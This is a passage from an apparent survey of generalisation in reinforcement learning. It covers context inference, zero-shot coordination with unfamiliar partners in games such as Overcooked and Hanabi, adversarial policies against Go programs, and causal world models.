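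A context encoder can add nothing if the current state already reveals the physics. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, measure how much the context would improve a prediction of the next state $s'$ for someone who already knows the current state and action. This quantity, which they call *predictive headroom*, is the conditional mutual information

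$$I(c;\, s' \mid s, a).$$

It is zero when knowing the context does not improve the prediction at all.

One of their tests is a grid with a hidden wind that pushes the agent in a constant direction. If every wind were equally likely at every interior position, the gain from knowing the wind would be 0.871 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits of information). But walls often block the push, and the agent's position is itself evidence of the wind, since an agent near the right-hand wall was probably pushed there by a wind from the left. Over the states an agent actually visited, the gain was only 0.077 nats. Moving the agent to a random position every two steps erased this evidence and raised the gain to 0.723 nats.

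In another test, actions failed with a hidden probability of up to 0.9. The headroom was 0.055, this time because knowing the failure rate barely helps predict whether the next action will fail. Even with all positions weighted equally, the gain from knowing the context was therefore only 0.062.

A small gain from context inference on a benchmark such as CARL may therefore mean that there was little to infer. Smirnov and colleagues used random actions and measured only one-step predictions, so headroom could differ for a trained policy or a longer plan. A context encoder might also make learning easier even when headroom is low.

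### Recent models with context

Recent work extends context inference to models with more built-in physics and to models that serve many tasks. *Physics-Informed Causal Reasoning for Nonstationary Robot Dynamics* (2026) estimates four context numbers $z$ from a robot's recent torques and movements. It then predicts the acceleration of the joints from an equation of motion:

$$\ddot q = H_z(q)^{-1}\left(\tau - f_z(q, \dot q) - g_z(q)\right).$$

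Here $q$ is the list of joint angles, $\tau$ the motor torques, $H_z$ the robot's inertia, $f_z$ the forces that depend on speed, and $g_z$ the pull of gravity. The context rescales and shifts features inside the networks that determine these terms, much as an adapter does. The model updates $z$ as new observations arrive but does not predict future changes.

A *behavioural foundation model* trains on a large set of recorded behaviour without a particular task, and at test time produces a policy for whatever reward function the user specifies. One common design learns $M^\pi(s,a,s^+)$, the discounted time the agent will spend in each future state $s^+$, and computes the value of an action as

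$$Q_r^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s^+} r(s^+)\, M^\pi(s,a,s^+).$$

The user can change the reward $r$ freely, but $M^\pi$ depends on the transition function. If the robot's load changes, the model combines the right reward with outdated predictions of where the robot's actions lead. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) addresses this problem.

*Scaling to Adapt* (2026) tests how far a world model can adapt from examples alone, with its weights fixed and up to 256 recent transitions as context. In a grid world, the model trained on individual mechanisms and then had to predict the results of actions when two of these mechanisms operated together. Its accuracy rose from 31.6% with no transitions to 69.3% with 256. In a task with continuous movement, the strength of the agent's push lay outside the training values. The rate at which the model identified the correct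 next image rose from 11.7% to 32.9% with 256 transitions.

Adapting to a new kind of rule was harder. When the grid contained a gate that blocked horizontal movement, a rule absent from training, the extra transitions improved the model's overall accuracy but reduced its accuracy in the cases where the gate should have stopped the agent. The model often predicted that the agent would pass through.

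## New co-players: unfamiliar partners and opponents

In a co-player shift, the kitchen, images and physics can stay the same as in training while the other player behaves differently. Most agents for multiplayer games train by self-play, playing with or against copies of themselves. Self-play has produced programs that beat the best human players at chess, Go and poker. Carroll and colleagues tested whether it also produces good partners.

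In one study, agents learned to play in five *Overcooked* kitchens. Some trained by self-play, some in a population whose members trained with one another, and some with a network that imitated human players. Each of sixty people recruited online then cooked in all five kitchens with one type of agent. In three kitchens, people scored higher with the agents trained with the imitation network than with either of the other types. In the remaining two, they scored about as high as with the better of the other types.

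The differences were larger in simulation, where a second imitation network replaced the human. Carroll and colleagues suspect that real people learned to work around an agent's habits, which the network could not do. In a kitchen with two pots, for example, the self-play agents used only the top one and waited there for soup while the human filled the bottom one.

### Why self-play suits opponents better than partners

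In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Such a game has a value $v^*$, the return a player can secure by playing optimally. If $u(\pi, \pi_o)$ is the agent's expected return against an opponent with policy $\pi_o$, an optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$u(\pi^*, \pi_o) \ge v^* \quad \text{for every } \pi_o.$$

An unfamiliar opponent therefore cannot push the agent's expected return below $v^*$, and an opponent's mistakes can only raise it. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) points out that optimal policies are interchangeable against optimal opponents. So if there are several, it does not matter which one self-play finds.

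An agent that assumes its co-player will play optimally is protected against the co-player's mistakes in competitive games, but not in cooperative ones. Carroll and colleagues compare two small games in which the agent moves first and assumes that the human will reply optimally. In the competitive game, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7 if the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it expects 8 points, but a mistake leaves both players with 1, the worst possible result.

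Partners can also fail without either of them making a mistake. Suppose two cooks meet in a narrow passage, and each steps to their own left or right. They pass if they choose the same side and block each other otherwise. Both receive the score shown:

| | Partner steps left | Partner steps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent steps left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent steps right** | 0 | 1 |

Stepping left is a *convention*, one of several equally good ways to coordinate that works only if the partner follows it too. In some self-play runs the agents learn to step left, and in others they learn to step right. If the two are equally common, agents from separate runs average 0.5 in cross-play, which is no better than stepping at random. This can't be predicted from the self-play score, which is a perfect 1 in every run.

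### Two versions of the problem

One name for cooperation with unfamiliar partners is *ad hoc teamwork*, a term from Stone and colleagues (2010). It describes an agent joining teammates whose behaviour its designer did not choose, such as a robot joining an existing football team. The agent usually has to learn about its teammates while working with them.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) defines *zero-shot coordination* more narrowly. Several designers separately train agents for the same cooperative game. The designers may agree in advance on a training method but not on a convention, and their agents must then play together without further training. For example, self-driving cars from different firms might meet in an unfamiliar traffic situation. Each agent's partners are new to it, but they were also designed to work with unfamiliar partners.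 Many later papers use the two terms interchangeably and include human partners in both.

### Other-Play: randomising over symmetries

Left and right are interchangeable in the passage game because swapping the labels changes nothing else. A *symmetry* $\sigma$ is a relabelling of states, actions and observations that leaves the game the same:

$$T(\sigma(s') \mid \sigma(s), \sigma(a)) = T(s' \mid s, a), \qquad R(\sigma(s), \sigma(a), \sigma(s')) = R(s, a, s'),$$

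with a matching condition for observations. Other-Play, the method of Hu and colleagues, looks for a policy that works well with relabelled versions of itself. If $\Sigma$ is the set of symmetries, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\sigma \sim \Sigma}\left[\mathcal{R}(\pi, \sigma(\pi))\right].$$

Self-play has the same objective without the relabelling. Other-Play can run on top of any self-play algorithm:

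1. At the start of each episode, draw a random symmetry for each player separately.
2. Present the game to each player through its own relabelling, and translate its actions back.
3. Update the policy with the shared reward as usual.

In a second small game, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine, so two agents trained separately match about one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Other-Play treats the nine levers as interchangeable, so an agent cannot count on its partner picking the same one. Both agents therefore choose the tenth lever and score 0.9.

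Hu and colleagues then used *Hanabi*, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players give each other a limited number of hints about colour or rank and try to play the cards in order, scoring at most 25 points. The symmetries are the 120 ways to permute the five colours. The base algorithm was SAD, which was then the strongest algorithm for *Hanabi*. Some versions also learned to predict which of their own cards they could play. The table gives average scores for twelve agents of each type, trained with different random seeds and network designs.

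| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost the same, but the cross-play scores range from near failure to near perfection. One SAD agent hinted a colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play its second card. Other-Play removes conventions tied to a particular colour, but card prediction alone helped even more, probably because it encourages agents to act on what hints literally reveal.

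Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, which had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in random seed. A good cross-play score between seeds is therefore weak evidence that an agent can play with people. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines whether such a score is good evidence that an agent can play with partners whose implementation details differ.

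Other-Play assumes that the designer knows the game's symmetries and that the partner also trained with Other-Play. Even then, several policies may be equally good under its objective but incompatible with one another. Treutlein and colleagues add a rule for choosing among them and prove that the extended method is optimal for a formal version of the problem.

Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding the symmetries of a given game is computationally hard. They instead use a hierarchy in which each level learns the best response to the level below. Hu and colleagues had tried this and got cross-play scores of only about 1 point, but Cui and colleagues made it competitive by training all the levels at the same time.

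### Fictitious Co-Play: practising with many partners

Another approach is to train the agent to recognise which of several conventions its partner follows. If two cooks meet ten times in the passage, an agent with memory can guess once and then copy its partner's last choice. With a partner who always steps to the same side, it averages 9.5 points out of 10.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) to train such agents:

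1. Train 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random seed.
2. Save three checkpoints of each: the untrained network, the network when it reaches half its final reward, and the finished network.
3. Freeze all 96 partners.
4. Train a new agent to earn the highest average return with partners drawn at random from this pool.

Partners from different seeds have different conventions, and those from different checkpoints have different levels of skill. Removing the early checkpoints reduced the number of soups the agent delivered with an imitation of a human player from 10.6 to 4.7, and with an untrained partner from 8.6 to 1.0. Agents that train only with experts get no practice at doing most of the work themselves.

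In a study with 114 people, FCP agents scored higher on average than agents trained by self-play, in a population, or with an imitation of human players. Participants also preferred them. Where a kitchen had two pots, the FCP agents used them almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

Because FCP freezes its pool, it assumes that partners do not adapt, which can matter when they do. For example, if both cooks in the passage copy the side the other last chose, one initial mismatch makes them swap sides at every meeting, and they never pass.

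FCP also assumes that partners are trying to maximise the game's reward, even if some do so badly. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) built a kitchen where cooks could make onion or tomato soup, but the tomatoes were further away. Every agent in the FCP pool learned to make only onion soup. When a partner preferred tomatoes, the final agent kept adding onions to the same pot, and the mixed soup was worthless.

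Hidden-Utility Self-Play gives the training partners additional reward functions with random weights on events such as picking up a tomato. The main agent still maximises the original reward, and it learns to work with partners who have their own preferences. When paired with real people, it earned more reward than agents trained with earlier methods. The designer has to list the events that people might care about.

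### Making the partners more diverse

Different seeds do not guarantee different behaviour, as the onion kitchen showed. Maximum Entropy Population-based Training (MEP) therefore adds a reward for diversity when it trains the pool. For $n$ partners with policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$, it maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{R}(\pi_i, \pi_i) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_s\left[H(\bar\pi(\cdot \mid s))\right], \qquad \bar\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a \mid s).$$

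The entropy $H$ measures how evenly the average policy $\bar\pi$ spreads its probability over the actions, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the bonus. If two partners always step left in the passage, the entropy is 0. If one always steps left and the other always steps right, the entropy is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and both still earn full reward in self-play.

Entropy measures differences in actions, which need not be differences in strategy. Two cooks who take different routes to the same pot raise the entropy but give the main agent little new to learn. Another method, LIPO, rewards partners for scoring badly with one another, which pushes them towards incompatible conventions. But partners can also earn this reward by sabotaging the game whenever they detect a stranger. A later method, CoMeDi, adds training that discourages sabotage.

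Efficient End-to-End Training, or E3T (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2023), does without a pool. The training partner is a mixture of the agent's current policy and random play,

$$\pi_p = (1-\varepsilon)\,\pi + \varepsilon\,\pi_{\text{random}},$$

and the agent also learns to predict its partner's next action. This is much cheaper than training dozens of partners. However, the partner mostly keeps the agent's own convention. In the passage game with $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the partner of an agent that always steps left also steps left 80% of the time. The agent gets practice with mistakes but little with a partner who consistently steps right.

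### Generating new partners

A pool of any size contains only a finite number of partners. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, train a model that can generate new ones. Their method, GAMMA, uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses examples into a few numbers and reconstructs them:

1. Record games played by a pool of agents, by people, or by both.
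2. Train an encoder $q(z \mid \tau)$ to summarise each recorded game $\tau$ as a list of numbers $z$, which stands for the player's style.
3. Train a decoder $p(a_t \mid z, h_t)$ to predict the player's next action from $z$ and the history $h_t$ of the game so far.
4. In each new training episode, draw a random $z$, let the decoder act as the partner, and train the main agent with PPO.

The encoder and decoder train together to maximise

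$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \tau)}\left[\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid z, h_t)\right] - \beta\, \text{KL}\left[q(z \mid \tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\right].$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second keeps the styles close to a standard normal distribution, so a random draw of $z$ is likely to produce a plausible player, including one whose style lies between those in the recordings. With a small amount of human data, the designer can also fine-tune the model and draw $z$ from around the average human style.

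Liang and colleagues tested the agents with 80 people in two kitchens. In the harder one, which offered both onion and tomato soup, agents trained directly with an MEP pool scored 64, while those trained with partners generated from the same pool scored 88. Adding human data gave the best results in both kitchens, 43% to 60% above the strongest earlier method.

A generator of training partners cannot produce behaviour that is missing from its data. For example, the partners in the CoMeDi pool never used tomatoes, and neither did the partners generated from that pool, so agents trained with them did poorly with people.

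Results conflict on the value of human data. Strouse and colleagues found that training with a varied pool of artificial partners worked better than training with an imitation of human players. In the harder kitchen used by Liang and colleagues, training with an imitation of human players beat training with any of the artificial pools. One likely reason is that artificial pools miss more human strategies as the number of possible strategies grows.

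The methods make different assumptions about the partners an agent will meet:

| Method | Training partners | Assumption about test partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Copies of the agent | They follow the same convention |
| Other-Play | Relabelled copies | They also use Other-Play |
| Fictitious Co-Play | Frozen self-play agents of varying skill | They pursue the game's reward and do not adapt |
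| MEP | A pool with more varied actions | Same as FCP, with a wider range of behaviour |
| E3T | The agent mixed with random play | They resemble the agent but make mistakes |
| GAMMA | Players drawn from a generative model | Their style lies within or between the recorded ones |

### Partners who may stop helping

Training together can also teach an agent to leave the work to its partner. Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, study games in which players share a reward but each is penalised for its own effort. In one example, two players each receive 1 point if at least one of them works, and each player who works loses 0.4 points. If one player always works, the other does best by doing nothing. Two free-riders from separate training runs earn nothing when paired.

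Their remedy is to make each agent cautious about what its partner will do. If the partner's policy is $\pi_p$, the agent values its own policy $\pi$ at

$$\min_{p}\left[u(\pi, p) + \frac{1}{\tau}\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_p)\right],$$

where $u$ is the agent's expected return after its private costs and $\tau$ sets the degree of caution. An imaginary adversary replaces the partner's policy with a worse one, $p$, but pays a penalty for moving far from $\pi_p$. Suppose the partner works 95% of the time. Doing nothing earns 0.95 on average, and working earns a certain 0.6. With $\tau = 10$, the cautious value of doing nothing falls to about 0.30, so the agent works.

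Qu and colleagues prove that, in symmetric two-player games of this kind, making the agents cautious enough rules out any given degree of free-riding at equilibrium. Their algorithm, SRPO, trains an adversary network alongside each agent. They tested it in a version of *Overcooked* that penalised each cook for moving and colliding. In all 30 seeds, ordinary PPO produced a pair in which one cook avoided moving. SRPO agents shared the work, received more reward, and did about as well with partners from other runs as with their own training partners. They also did much better than FCP agents.

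In a game where two chasers must catch a runner, SRPO scored slightly lower than PPO in training, but its performance fell much less when the partner or the runner was new. SRPO also improved debates between language models over school mathematics problems. For one pair of small models trained separately, the share of problems that both answered correctly rose from 71.0% to 84.8%. Five other pairings gained between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points.

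But caution does not solve the problem of conventions. If a partner in the passage steps left 95% of the time, then under the same formula stepping left is worth about 0.30 and stepping right almost 0. The cautious agent therefore still steps left, while an agent from another run may step right.

### Learning to recognise a partner

FCP and GAMMA both depend on the agent working out during the episode what kind of partner it has. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) tested whether this requires a special component in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*. They used PPO to train an ordinary recurrent network, which has a memory, with only the game's reward. The partners differed in how quickly they prepared ingredients and served soup, and the agent had an extra action for telling its partner which job to do.

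The trained agents assigned unfamiliar partners mostly to the job those partners did faster. They outperformed agents without memory and agents that had trained with a single partner. When a partner with the opposite strengths took over halfway through an episode, soup production fell, then recovered as the agent reassigned the work.

Mon-Williams and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the partner's speeds from the agent's memory. The classifiers' accuracy rose during each episode as the agent gained experience with its partner. Accuracy was much lower for agents that had trained with the same variety of partners but could not assign jobs, and lower even than for agents that had met only one partner. The agents therefore learned to represent their partners in detail only when the information could change what they did.

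In a further experiment, agents that could observe only their own position, direction and held object still delivered 9.43 soups per episode with new partners. Agents trained with a single partner delivered 5.8, and agents without memory delivered 1.08. These partners varied in how often they acted at random, not in their conventions. The main experiments also gave agents direct control over the partner's job, which an agent working with a person would rarely have.

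### When the partner is out of sight

In most *Overcooked* studies, each agent can see the whole kitchen. *OvercookedV2* (2025) restricted the agents' view, and *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) developed a method for such settings. A limited view hides the partner's current actions. It also makes the recordings used to train a generative model less informative, because different playing styles can look alike when part of the game is missing.

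Their method, PIP, addresses both problems. A teacher autoencoder learns from the combined views of both players, and a student autoencoder learns to produce similar styles from one player's view. The student's decoder then generates training partners, much as in GAMMA. The main agent also has a separate memory that learns to predict where its partner is and what the partner will do next. This memory trains on recorded partner positions and actions, but during play the agent receives only its own view.

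Yang and colleagues tested the agents in a cooking game where each cook sees a seven-by-seven area. The table gives average rewards with 12 unfamiliar partners in each of four kitchens.

| Method | Open | Hallway | Forced coordination | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | 142 | 57 | 22 | 48 |
| MEP | 116 | 58 | 18 | 51 |
| E3T | 55 | 45 | 21 | 28 |
| GAMMA | 163 | 58 | 20 | 49 |
| GOAT | 166 | 62 | 19 | 77 |
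| PIP | 249 | 78 | 25 | 126 |

PIP's advantage was greatest in the ring-shaped kitchen, where the narrow loop makes a hidden partner's position easier to predict. The differences in the forced-coordination kitchen were within the margin of error. In the open kitchen, the improved generator alone raised GAMMA's score from 163 to 182, and the predictions about the partner accounted for the rest of the gain. In a study with 66 people, PIP also scored higher than GAMMA and GOAT, a later generative method that searches for partners the agent coordinates poorly with. Participants ranked PIP first most often.

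Another of their tests used Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games that Google DeepMind built to measure generalisation to new co-players. Each game, called a substrate, comes with trained bots that the agents being tested must not encounter during their own training. The games include competition and conflicts of interest as well as cooperation. In a two-player mining game with three of these bots, PIP scored 214, GAMMA 171 and GOAT 153.

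Yang and colleagues trained separate agents for each kitchen or game, so these results concern new partners in familiar environments. Carroll and colleagues had suggested that training one agent on many layouts might itself produce more general ways of coordinating, and Jha and colleagues later tested this idea.

### Opponents: cycles and fictitious self-play

The guarantee for zero-sum games applies to an optimal policy, but self-play does not always find one. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that learns to beat its latest version moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, so it makes no lasting progress.

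In *fictitious play*, which Brown proposed in 1951, each player responds to the average of the opponent's past choices instead of the latest one. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response after one round of rock is paper. Paper remains a best response until it makes up enough of the average for scissors to do better. Each later switch takes longer, and the average approaches one third for each choice, which is the optimal strategy. The average converges to an optimal strategy in all two-player zero-sum games.

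*Fictitious self-play* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) extends the idea to games with many steps. Reinforcement learning finds an approximate best response to the opponents' average policy, and supervised learning updates a model of that average. A common simplification is to train the agent against randomly selected saved versions of itself. Fictitious Co-Play takes its name from this practice, but it uses the saved versions to represent less skilled partners rather than to prevent cycles.

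Optimal play protects an agent from losing, but it does not take advantage of a weak opponent. The optimal strategy for rock-paper-scissors earns an average of 0 even against someone who always plays rock. To do better, the agent must recognise the opponent's strategy.

*OPtions as REsponses* (Vezhnevets, Wu and colleagues, 2020) studies unfamiliar opponents in a grid game. Two players collect rocks, papers and scissors, then confront each other and score according to what each has collected. Each player sees only a small area, but missing items give it a clue to what the opponent has taken. The test opponents included agents trained with extra rewards for collecting one particular item.

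Their agent, OPRE, divides the decision into two levels. One part of the network estimates which group of situations the opponent is in, and another contains a learned response to each group. The agent learns these groups during training from the opponent's recorded observations, but when it plays, it must estimate the group from its own observations. OPRE generalised to the unfamiliar opponents, while the standard agents did not.

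### Exploitability and the attacks on Go programs

A designer who wants protection against every opponent needs to know the worst possible result. The *exploitability* of a policy is the amount by which its worst result falls below the value of the game:

$$\text{Exploitability}(\pi) = v^* - \min_{\pi_o} u(\pi, \pi_o).$$

Suppose a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so the player's exploitability is 0.25 points per round. An optimal policy has an exploitability of 0.

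The minimum covers every possible opponent, so it cannot be calculated exactly for a game as large as Go. Researchers can instead freeze the agent and train an adversary solely to beat it. The adversary's success gives a lower bound on exploitability. If it fails, a better adversary might still succeed.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. KataGo had learned mainly through self-play and could beat any human. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, so KataGo's exploitability was close to the maximum.

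The adversary won by exploiting a specific error in KataGo's evaluation rather than by playing Go well. It led KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe, and then surrounded and captured the group. Such positions had apparently been too rare in self-play for KataGo to learn to evaluate them. The same attack worked against other strong Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without computer help.

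KataGo's developers included the attack in its training, but the weakness remained. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, repeatedly training the program against new adversaries, and replacing its convolutional network with a vision transformer. Some of these stopped known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring.

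An unfamiliar opponent can beat a strong Go program by playing in a way that leads to states the program has not learned to handle. The programs' strength came from the positions that arise between strong players, and a different style of play can take the game away from those positions. This can happen even though Go should be a favourable case for robustness, since its rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and the program trains against an opponent that is trying to win.

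## How far the four kinds of change are the same problem

KataGo's defeat could count as a co-player shift or a state shift, since a new opponent led it into unfamiliar positions. Many changes can similarly be described in more than one way. Two changes can have the same mathematical form and still need different methods, so this overlap doesn't mean that one method could handle all four kinds.

### One hidden bit, several descriptions

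An agent stands in a corridor and presses "left" or "right" at each step. Its screen shows a number $o$, the distance to a goal, which is positive when the goal appears to the right. A hidden bit $b$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and stays constant for the whole episode. If $a$ is $+1$ for "right" and $-1$ for "left", each press changes the number on the screen to

$$o' = o - ba.$$

When $b = +1$, pressing towards the goal brings it closer. When $b = -1$, the same press takes the agent further away. Let $x$ be the agent's true position and $g$ the goal's. At least three mechanisms produce this behaviour:

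| Mechanism | Kind of shift | Movement | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed controls | Dynamics | $x' = x + ba$ | $o = g - x$ |
| Mirrored camera | Observation | $x' = x + a$ | $o = b(g - x)$ |
| A driver who inverts commands | Co-player | $x' = x + u$, where the driver chooses $u = ba$ | $o = g - x$ |

If the agent loses one point per step until it reaches the goal, the same presses lead to the same screens and rewards under all three mechanisms. Any given policy therefore earns the same return under all three, and the agent cannot tell which mechanism is operating.

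Suppose the screen starts at 5 and there is no wall next to the agent. The number of steps it needs depends on what it knows and remembers:

| Agent | Steps if $b = +1$ | Steps if $b = -1$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the bit | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Presses "right", then uses the result | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Always presses "right" | 5 | Never arrives | None |

The last agent is deterministic and has no memory, and no agent of that type can do better. To get from 5 to 4, such an agent must press "right" for one value of the bit and "left" for the other, but it presses the same button whenever the screen shows 5, so it fails in at least half the cases. Choosing at random avoids permanent failure but is slow. If the corridor ends ten steps from the goal, an agent that presses each button with equal probability needs 80 steps on average.

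The bit can also be part of the state. The pair $(x, b)$ then has a single transition function, and a corridor with reversed controls is an unfamiliar starting state. The contextual MDP includes every context in the state in this way, so any change of context is formally a change in the initial-state distribution. Kirk and colleagues note that even a random environment could be treated as a family of deterministic ones, with the random seed as the context, although they choose not to do this.

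An observer who sees the true state can still tell the mechanisms apart. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) splits one step of interaction into separate factors for the starting state, observation, action, next state and reward. If one factor changes in situations that occur, the joint distribution of all these variables changes too, and no change in another factor can cancel the effect.

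However, changes can cancel out in the observations alone. In their example, an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7 and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, but its camera shows a mirror image. It sees "left" 70% of the time both times, so it cannot detect the change until it moves. In the corridor, moving reveals the bit but not the mechanism. Wibowo and colleagues leave open how to identify the changed factor from data.

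### Treating a partner as part of the physics

The same rewriting works for any co-player with a fixed policy. If the partner chooses action $a^p$ with probability $\pi_p(a^p \mid s)$, the agent faces the transition function

$$T_p(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{a^p} \pi_p(a^p \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, a^p).$$

When the agent doesn't know the partner's policy, that policy is formally a hidden part of the state, as a floor's unknown friction would be. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) describes this as a single-agent POMDP, in which the agent's history matters because it carries information about the other agents. Game theorists use the same construction when they give each player a private "type". Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, equates this construction with the one for an MDP with a hidden parameter.

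Garrido-Merchán also explains that the correspondence is exact while the other agents' policies are frozen, but fails when they learn at the same time, because $T_p$ then changes during training. A similar problem arises when a cooperative game is treated as one MDP whose actions are the players' joint choices. This gives the correct best return, but it does not determine which of several equally good joint choices each player will pick. In the passage game, a central planner can choose left for both cooks, but cooks trained separately still have to arrive at the same convention.

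A partner can also react within an episode, even if its policy never changes. Suppose the driver in the corridor starts by inverting commands and switches between inverting and obeying after every move away from the goal. The agent presses "right", and its distance from the goal grows from 5 to 6. The agent concludes that commands have the opposite effect and presses "left". The driver has switched to obeying, so the distance grows to 7. If both keep correcting in this way, they move away from the goal forever.

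The agent's strategy would have reached the goal in seven steps with reversed wiring. Always pressing "right" would reach the goal in seven steps with this driver, but never with reversed wiring. Adding the driver's memory to the state would restore the single-agent description, but this hidden variable would respond to the agent's actions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes more generally that when other agents' actions depend on what an agent does, the environment it faces depends on its own policy.

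Friction also does not depend on which policy the designer has trained, so it is reasonable to assume, as the contextual MDP does, that the distribution $p(c)$ is independent of the policy. But an opponent can study the finished agent and choose the strategy that hurts it most, as KataGo's adversary did. Good average performance against a fixed set of opponents does not protect the agent from this.

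### When one policy is optimal in every context

In symbols, Irpan and Song's *principle of unchanged optimality* requires a policy $\pi^*$ with

$$\mathcal{R}(\pi^*, \mathcal{M}_c) = \max_\pi \mathcal{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}_c) \quad \text{for every } c.$$

The principle holds automatically when the contexts are random seeds that only set the starting state, because the best policy for the original environment is also the best for each seed. It also holds when only irrelevant textures change. It fails for a policy without memory when the best action depends on gravity that the agent cannot observe or on a partner's unknown convention.

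The kind of shift does not determine whether the principle holds. A mirrored camera is an observation shift, but it reverses the best action in the corridor. The principle also holds for some dynamics shifts and fails for others, as the tasks of Benad and colleagues showed.

Irpan and Song describe what happens when the principle fails. A policy trained on a few contexts can fit some of them individually, but as the number of contexts grows, training pulls the policy towards an average of their different optimal policies, and this average may perform poorly. The best policy for the training set is then no longer the one the designer wants.

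The principle holds again when the agent's input includes the context. In the corridor, an agent that receives $b$ can press "right" when $o$ and $b$ have the same sign and "left" otherwise. This policy takes five steps for either value of $b$.

Irpan and Song also suggest giving the policy its history, so that it can infer the context. In the corridor this restores the principle only approximately, because the first press is still a guess. Starting $n$ steps from the goal, the agent needs $n$ steps if it guesses correctly and $n + 2$ if it doesn't, an average of $n + 1$. The extra step matters little in a long corridor. If there is a wall directly behind the agent, a wrong press leaves it in place, and the average is $n + \tfrac{1}{2}$.

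If there is a pit behind the agent instead of a wall, memory does not help, because a wrong first press ends the episode. Memory can therefore make one policy nearly optimal in every context if the agent can test the context safely and with little loss of reward, and if the context then stays the same long enough for the agent to use what it has learned. The epistemic POMDP creates a similar need for memory when the agent is uncertain because it has seen too few levels.

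### Ignoring a cue or using it

Many methods for observation shift train the agent to ignore some feature of its input, but whether a cue is worth ignoring can depend on the test. Suppose half the kitchen floors are blue and half are white, and half are icy and half are dry. With the earlier invented returns for running (200 on a dry floor, 40 on ice), walking (100) and testing the floor first (190 or 90), the averages depend on whether colour indicates ice:

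| Policy | Blue always means ice | Colour is unrelated to ice |
|---|---|---|
| Run on white, walk on blue | 150 | 110 |
| Ignore colour and run | 120 | 120 |
| Ignore colour and test the floor | 140 | 140 |

An encoder that gives blue and white floors the same representation keeps the agent from being misled when the colour is only decoration. But it also discards the colour when it would warn of a slippery floor, and no later layer can recover it. The cook who tests the floor does well in both cases because sliding shows whether it is slippery. If a fall would end the episode, the colour might be the only warning the cook could safely use.

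If blue floors were icy during training, bisimulation would keep them separate from white floors, even if someone later painted dry floors blue. To respond correctly, the agent would need to know why blue and ice occurred together. If cold weather causes ice and ice looks blue, colour remains a useful cue when the weather changes, but not when someone repaints the floor.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that robust agents must have learned causal relationships of this sort, which is a strong argument that different shifts share a common requirement. They represent the environment as a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, with a probability distribution for each variable given its causes. An intervention changes one variable directly, such as by fixing its value or adding a constant to it. The agent is told which intervention has occurred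 and must choose a good policy without further training.

The proof considers gradually changing mixtures of interventions and finds the points where the agent's best decision switches. In almost all environments of the type the paper studies, these points are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and its probabilities. If the agent's regret is at most $\delta$, the reconstruction is approximate, with an error that grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. The paper also proves the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

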